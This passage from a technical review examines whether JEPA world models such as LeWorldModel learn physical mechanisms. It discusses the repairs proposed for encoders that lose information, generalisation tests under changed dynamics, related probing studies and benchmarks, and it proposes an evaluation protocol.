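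Which repair works evidently depends on what the encoder has lost. The most informative comparison is with a model trained to predict the physical state from each image latent, much as the Fourier head does. This raised the $R^2$ for the object's position from 0.978 to 0.991, but the error ratio was 0.373 and success was 53.7%, no better than without the labels. Predicting the next physical state directly didn't help either. In these scenes the latent already contained the object's position, so the labels could restore little. In the two-ball test, the latent lacked the red ball's position, and similar labels raised success from 1% to 92%.

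Extra physical information isn't enough by itself. When Wen and colleagues paired each video with the physical states from another, success fell to 3.6%. Better forecasts didn't always improve control. On single tasks, the error ratio fell in all four environments, but success rose clearly only in Two-Room (from 74.7% to 94.8%) and on the OGBench block task (from 64.9% to 78.7%). Success on Push-T and Reacher hardly changed.

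### A missing term or a mistaken principle

The two-ball test shows that an encoder can predict latents and avoid collapse yet still discard information a planner needs. A critic can fairly say that JEPAs worked on standard tasks partly because the scenes contain little besides what the planner needs. In Push-T with a fixed appearance, for example, almost nothing varies except the agent and the block.

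A defender can answer that every successful repair described here for LeWorldModel keeps latent prediction and adds something to it. Such additions are also consistent with the original proposal, since LeCun suggested hand-chosen targets in 2022. Maes and colleagues' best setting for PLDM gave the action-recovery term zero weight, but they tuned it on a task whose appearance didn't vary, where that term may help least.

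This defence is convincing for action recovery, which uses only data that an action-conditioned JEPA already has. It is less convincing for the other repairs:

| Repair | Extra information during training |
|---|---|
| Action recovery | None beyond the recorded actions |
| AVL-JEPA | None beyond the recorded actions (it adds artificial noise) |
| Fourier head | Bounding boxes of the chosen objects |
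| JEPA-x | Shape, size and pose of every object, and the pose of the hand |
| Learning from reward | The reward for a particular task |

JEPAs were meant to learn from observation without such labels. In the main experiments, the simulator supplied the boxes for the Fourier head, and someone had to choose which objects got one. The same paper shows that pretrained vision networks can find similar boxes without human labelling, though the head was not trained on them. Small random errors in the boxes lowered success with three white balls only from 81.2% to 75.9%, so imperfect labels might be good enough. JEPA-x needs far more detailed information, and Wen and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

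If engineers must add another label each time they discover an omission, they are specifying the state themselves and the network is learning to read it from images. The principle would be better supported if one general term recovered the dinosaur, the cactuses and the red ball without anyone naming them. MotionJEPA's results on the dinosaur game are encouraging in this respect. Reconstruction also kept the relevant features in the toy scenes of Sobal and Pendharkar, but it did so by keeping the leaves as well.

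The problem is harder for models trained on passive video, such as V-JEPA 2, because even recovering the actions would first require another network to estimate what they were.

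## Tests that change the world

Most of the evidence so far comes from environments like those the model was trained on. There, a network that has learned a mechanism can make the same predictions as one that has learned only a local regularity. Changing the environment can show which of these a network has learned, because the mechanism may still hold when the regularity fails.

### Unseen robot arms

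Liu and colleagues tested whether A-JEPA, their model with action-dependent noise, transfers to new robots. They trained it on recordings of Baxter, Kuka and WidowX robot arms, froze it, and tested it on Franka and Sawyer arms. The model predicted up to 20 steps ahead from one encoded frame and the recorded actions. The table gives the $R^2$ of the predicted latents, averaged over three training runs.

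| Unseen arm | Steps ahead | A-JEPA | LeWorldModel | PLDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka | 1 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Franka | 20 | 0.91 | 0.01 | −8.73 |
| Sawyer | 1 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Sawyer | 20 | 0.90 | 0.52 | −13.32 |

A-JEPA's lead is large, but the columns don't measure the same thing. Each model here predicts its own eight-number latents, so a model whose latents omit the gripper's exact position has an easier task.

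A high score may not require predicting movement. Suppose 95% of the variance in a model's latents comes from differences between recordings, such as the background and camera angle, and 5% comes from movement within them. Once the arm has moved to an unrelated position, repeating the first latent gives a squared error of about twice that 5%, or 10% of the variance, so $R^2$ is about 0.90. The comparison does not include this no-change baseline. A-JEPA's training may also encourage latents of this kind, because it rewards distinguishing the real next latent from latents of other moments in the batch. If most of those come from other recordings, the background is enough to tell them apart.

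The two rival models also had little training data, only 9,300 transitions. Reading the gripper's position from each model's predicted latents and reporting the error in centimetres would make the comparison much more informative.

### Changes that the camera can't show

Unlike a new arm, a more slippery floor may not look any different. *Physically Viable World Models* (2026) describes a simulated test in which a robot hand pushes a wall along a path planned with V-JEPA 2. The same hand movement can have different results depending on the wall's friction and density, and the plan does not reliably adapt to them. The paper concludes that vision-based predictive models are not enough by themselves for this kind of control.

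That conclusion is reasonable, but the failure doesn't show that the network has learned no physics. Pinon, Orsini and colleagues (2026), in *LeMémoire*, write the best possible forecast from a short history $h_t$ as

$$P^\star(h_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \mid h_t}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[z_{t+1} \mid h_t, \xi]\,\big],$$

where $\xi$ stands for hidden properties such as friction. If a push moves a block 12 centimetres on a smooth table and 4 on a rough one, and the two tables look identical and are equally common, the best forecast under squared error is 8. It is wrong on both tables, and a physicist with the same information could do no better. A fair test therefore has to tell the model what has changed or let it find out.

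*Semigroup-JEPA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends LeWorldModel by giving the model the strength of gravity as part of its action input, and trains the model on its own multi-step rollouts. In the two-dimensional training scenes, gravity had an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The test used 25 values from −2, where objects fall upwards, to 10, which is 12 standard deviations above the training average.

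Given 20 frames of a tumbling square, the model forecast the next 44. Its errors in position, velocity and rotation were 31–48% lower than DINO-WM's, while the original LeWorldModel did about as well as DINO-WM. For a ball flying in three dimensions, its position error was about a third lower than DINO-WM's and about half LeWorldModel's. A model trained on triangles and squares transferred reasonably well to a "house" made of both.

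These scores come from a readout of the physical state, so they avoid the main weakness of the robot-arm test. Liu, Sun and colleagues subtract the readout's error on real frames from its error on predicted ones to isolate the error the rollout adds. But if an encoder dropped the object altogether, the readout would do equally badly on both, and the difference would be zero, a perfect score. Readers therefore need the absolute errors too.

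The results also leave open whether the model has learned how gravity works. An object dropped from rest falls $\tfrac12 g t^2$, so its predicted fall should grow in proportion to $g$, including outside the training range. Lower error than a rival's doesn't show that the predictions scale this way. The paper gives conflicting explanations of the improvement. Its abstract mostly attributes it to better features in the encoder, but its introduction reports that retraining the encoder from scratch made no difference, while retraining the predictor made the results worse.

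Pinon and colleagues' system infers how the world has changed from the agent's experience. It stores every transition the agent has experienced in its current world, along with the error that a predictor trained in the ordinary world would have made. A small network summarises these records in a code that the predictor receives as an extra input. The weights stay fixed during the test, and the memory carries over between episodes.

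Their benchmark, ShiftedWorlds, has 82 test conditions that change friction, damping, inertia, motor strength and delay, or the directions of commands. The table gives LeWorldModel's planning success in per cent, first without and then with the memory system.

| Change | Push-T | Reacher | OGBench-Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the training range | 64.9 → 86.3 | 50.3 → 80.5 | 71.4 → 86.4 |
| Outside the range | 54.3 → 72.3 | 11.9 → 28.9 | 62.7 → 82.6 |
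| Property never varied in training | 76.5 → 84.5 | 14.9 → 35.7 | 56.2 → 61.4 |
| Combined changes | 32.7 → 53.2 | 27.7 → 39.7 | 61.6 → 80.4 |

Training on varied worlds was not enough without the memory. The same model trained on the same worlds without memory succeeded in 50% of out-of-range Push-T episodes. Restricting the history to the current episode gave less than half of the memory's benefit.

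The gains suggest that the predictor can adjust to new dynamics without relearning everything, at least near the conditions it trained on. On Reacher, performance fell from 80.5% to 28.9% outside the training range, so the predictor seems to be interpolating between conditions it has seen rather than applying a general law. On Push-T, plain LeWorldModel handled changes to properties that had never varied in training better than changes inside the training range, so unfamiliar changes are not necessarily harder.

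A policy can also succeed in a changed world without making forecasts. GCBC, which imitates recorded actions and has no world model, beat plain LeWorldModel in all four groups on OGBench-Cube, although it almost always failed on Reacher.

### Same state, different route

Vafa and colleagues' same-state and different-state tests for sequence models can detect more specific faults. For two different states, the researchers list the shortest continuations that are legal from one and illegal from the other. Recall is the share of these that the network also treats as legal after a history leading to one state but not after a history leading to the other. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are correct. For two histories that end in the same state, any distinction is an error, so precision is 1 only if the network makes none.

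They applied the tests to their Manhattan taxi networks. The training routes were shortest paths, shortest paths on a map with randomly altered distances, or random walks. The last column of the table gives the share of valid routes when a random legal turn replaced the network's choice 10% of the time.

| Training routes | Probe for location | Same state, precision | Different states, precision | Different states, recall | Valid with detours |
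|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Altered distances | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without detours, at least 96% of each network's routes were valid. A probe also identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time, even in networks that failed when detours were added, so the probe scores alone would have greatly overstated the networks' abilities.

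The network trained on random walks handled detours much better, which fits the theory that varied actions reveal more about the world. It also had more data, with 91 million routes compared with 31 million for the network trained on altered distances and 2.9 million for the one trained on shortest paths. Quantity is probably not the main reason, because the altered-distance network handled detours no better than the shortest-path network despite having far more routes. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in the board game Othello, where a network trained on synthetic games passed their tests and one trained on championship games did not.

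The tests need some changes to work on a JEPA. On Push-T, LeWorldModel's forecast depends only on the last three frames and the actions, so two histories that end with the same inputs always get the same forecast. A more useful test would start from frames that show the same positions but differ in appearance, for example in the colour of the table. The researcher would run the same actions from both and measure the difference between the forecasts in centimetres.

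A test of whether the model separates different states could use two blocks that look the same but differ in weight. The agent shoves each block once, waits ten steps and shoves it again. The first shove reveals the weight, but LeWorldModel's inputs no longer include that shove by the time of the second, so the model must make the same prediction for both blocks. This failure follows from the design, so no experiment is needed to establish it. The memory in *LeMémoire* is meant to address this problem.

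Physical outcomes are also rarely legal or illegal, so a researcher would have to set a threshold, say 1 centimetre, and search the simulator for short action sequences that separate two states by more than that. Recall would be the share of these separations that the model also predicts, and precision would be the share of its predicted separations that occur in the simulator.

Detour tests need a similar adjustment. The taxi networks had no view of the street and had to track their position from the turns alone. A robot that takes a new frame after a forced detour can see where it is, so a comparable test would withhold new frames for several steps.

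### What a network extrapolates by

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied how a trained network learns a new task from a few examples. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions in new systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, but its estimates of the rest were poor.

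They repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that fitted the network's outputs. Each of five samples gave a different formula, and none was Newton's law. In one formula, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found the correct law every time.

A more general version of the test uses random labels instead of a chosen quantity like force. The researchers assign a random label to each state of a world, train the network on a small sample, and see how it labels the remaining inputs. Repeating this with many sets of labels shows which inputs the network tends to group together. A network that extrapolates by state will usually give the same label to two Othello games that have reached the same board.

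A transformer trained on Othello treated identical boards alike about as often as an untrained transformer (0.703 compared with 0.708) and separated different boards less often (0.624 compared with 0.843). The trained networks tended to group boards that allow the same next moves, since their original training had required no finer distinction. A JEPA might likewise group states that lead to similar next latents, even if those states respond differently to later actions.

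Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit result depended on design choices. Vafa, Chang and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and at the start of training the network had no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the bins' representations with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to past positions during training, which kept long forecasts stable.

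The length of the history determined which quantities a probe could read best. The probe recovered the shape of the orbit almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) from a network given 100 past positions, but recovered the force less well (about 0.9). When the network was given only two positions, the probe recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the shape less well. The paper calls the first network Keplerian, because it fits an ellipse, and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian network also made the better forecasts, so choosing the model with the lowest prediction error would have selected it over the Newtonian one.

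I would not read the probe result as a full rebuttal, however.

Over short time steps, the force is roughly proportional to $x_{t+1} - 2x_t + x_{t-1}$, where $x_t$ is the planet's position. A network that holds the planet's last two positions and an accurate forecast of the next therefore contains most of the information a linear probe needs to recover the force. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues didn't repeat the test of learning a force law from a few examples, and all their orbits had the same central mass. If the suns' masses varied, two positions would not determine the third, and the network would need a longer history, just as a robot needs one to work out a floor's friction.

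For a JEPA, the closest equivalent of the force task would be to predict the contact force between the agent and the block in Push-T, which a simulator can supply. The researcher would train the network further on a small number of contacts and test it on contacts elsewhere on the table. A formula that changed from one part of the table to another would suggest a collection of local rules. The comparison should include an untrained network and one that receives the true positions, to help show whether a poor result comes from the new training or from what the network had learned before.

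### What existing benchmarks measure

*Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2025) introduced WM-ABench, which has more than 100,000 questions from six simulators. The questions test 23 abilities in perception, such as judging speed or position, and prediction, such as choosing the picture that shows the result of a push. The wrong pictures come from running the simulator with a different action or from a different starting state, so they often look very similar to the right one.

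The researchers tested 15 vision-language models from 2024 and early 2025, but no JEPA. On a multi-step navigation task, the best model in the main comparison scored 43.8% and people scored 90%. Poor perception did not explain all the errors. When the researchers kept only the scenes the models had perceived correctly, accuracy at predicting collisions, slides and drops rose by at most about 4 percentage points.

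A JEPA could take the prediction half of this test by choosing the picture whose latent is closest to its forecast. Someone would first have to translate instructions such as "turn left" into the numerical actions the model accepts. The closest pictures would also have to differ in something the encoder represents, or the JEPA's choice between them would be no better than chance.

The survey by Wang and colleagues covers 200 works, including 18 benchmarks but only five JEPA models. Several of the benchmarks are for systems that generate video. MAG-Bench measures consistency over long periods, LiveBench tests whether things keep changing while out of view, and InterBench evaluates game worlds that follow instructions. A JEPA produces no video, so these benchmarks can't test it directly. Wang and colleagues also note that papers use different criteria to claim long-term stability, and that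 few report whether repeated runs give the same result.

Researchers have run JEPAs on the IntPhys surprise tests and on ShiftedWorlds. IntPhys involves no actions, and ShiftedWorlds scores whether a planner succeeds, so neither directly measures how accurately a model predicts the effect of an action after a known change.

### A protocol for JEPAs

The protocol below combines the methods discussed so far and is not an established benchmark. It requires a simulator like Push-T, in which the researcher can set the friction, the block's mass and the controls. The tests follow the four claims in order: the state is present in the representation, it is separable, the model predicts the effects of actions correctly, and the mechanisms it has learned still hold when the environment changes.

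All scores should be in the units of the true state, such as centimetres or degrees. The researcher fits a readout of the true state on latents of real frames, including frames from the changed environment, and applies it to predicted latents. Reporting the error on both kinds of latent shows whether the encoder lost the information or the predictor got it wrong. The baselines are forecasts of no change and forecasts made with shuffled actions.

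**Held-out combinations.** The training recordings include pushes from the left and pushes in the upper half of the table, but no pushes from the left in the upper half. The researcher then tests the readout and the forecasts on that missing combination. If the error is 1 centimetre on familiar combinations and 6 centimetres on the new one, the result supports the compression reading. A predictor trained on the true positions serves as a control. If its error rises just as much, the encoder is not the main problem.

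One test is to move a single object at a time. For example, the simulator moves the block, leaves the agent where it is and renders a new frame. If the readout for the agent moves too, the network may be computing the agent's position from the block's, because the two are usually close together in the recordings, and that would favour compression. A change in many latent coordinates would not be evidence for compression, since the latent may just be rotated.

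**Randomised actions.** The researcher trains one copy of the model on a skilled operator's recordings and another on an equal number of recordings with randomly chosen actions. The researcher then tests how well both copies predict the results of new random actions. If a model predicts the operator's recordings well but does little better than the shuffled-action baseline on random actions, compression is the better explanation. If only the copy trained on the operator's recordings fails, the failure comes from the training data rather than from latent prediction itself.

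**Matched pairs.** The simulator runs two different actions from the same saved state with the same random disturbances. Suppose the block moves 12 centimetres after one action and 2 after the other, and the model predicts 8 and 6. Its average error is 4 centimetres, not much better than the 5 it would get by predicting 7 both times. The difference between the two outcomes shows the failure more clearly, because the model predicts 2 centimetres and the true difference is 10. If predicted differences are consistently far too small, or appear in objects the action can't affect, that is evidence for compression. These pairs test interventions rather than counterfactuals, because a standard JEPA has no input for the outcome that actually happened.

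In one test, the researcher changes a single mechanism, such as the friction, the mass or the controls, and gives the model either the new value or a few examples. The researcher can replay the same actions before and after the change to check whether it affects outcomes enough to be worth testing.

Friction and mass make a good pair because physics specifies what should stay the same. A block that starts sliding at speed $v$ stops after a distance of

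$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is gravity. Halving the friction doubles the distance, while changing the mass makes no difference once the starting speed is fixed. A model that has adapted to a new mass should therefore still forecast the slide correctly from a given speed. If those forecasts get worse, or if adapting takes almost as many examples as training from scratch, the compression reading gains support.

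A stricter test is to swap the left and right controls. The model first sees examples in which the agent moves freely and never touches the block, and then has to forecast a push. Only the link between command and movement has changed, so a model that represents this link separately from contact should forecast the push correctly without further examples. If the model forecasts free movement correctly but gets pushes wrong, that would suggest it learned the two situations as separate patterns.

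Researchers cannot run matched pairs with a physical robot, but they can choose between two actions by coin toss over many trials and compare the average outcomes with the model's forecasts. This takes more trials and measures only average effects, but it needs no simulator.
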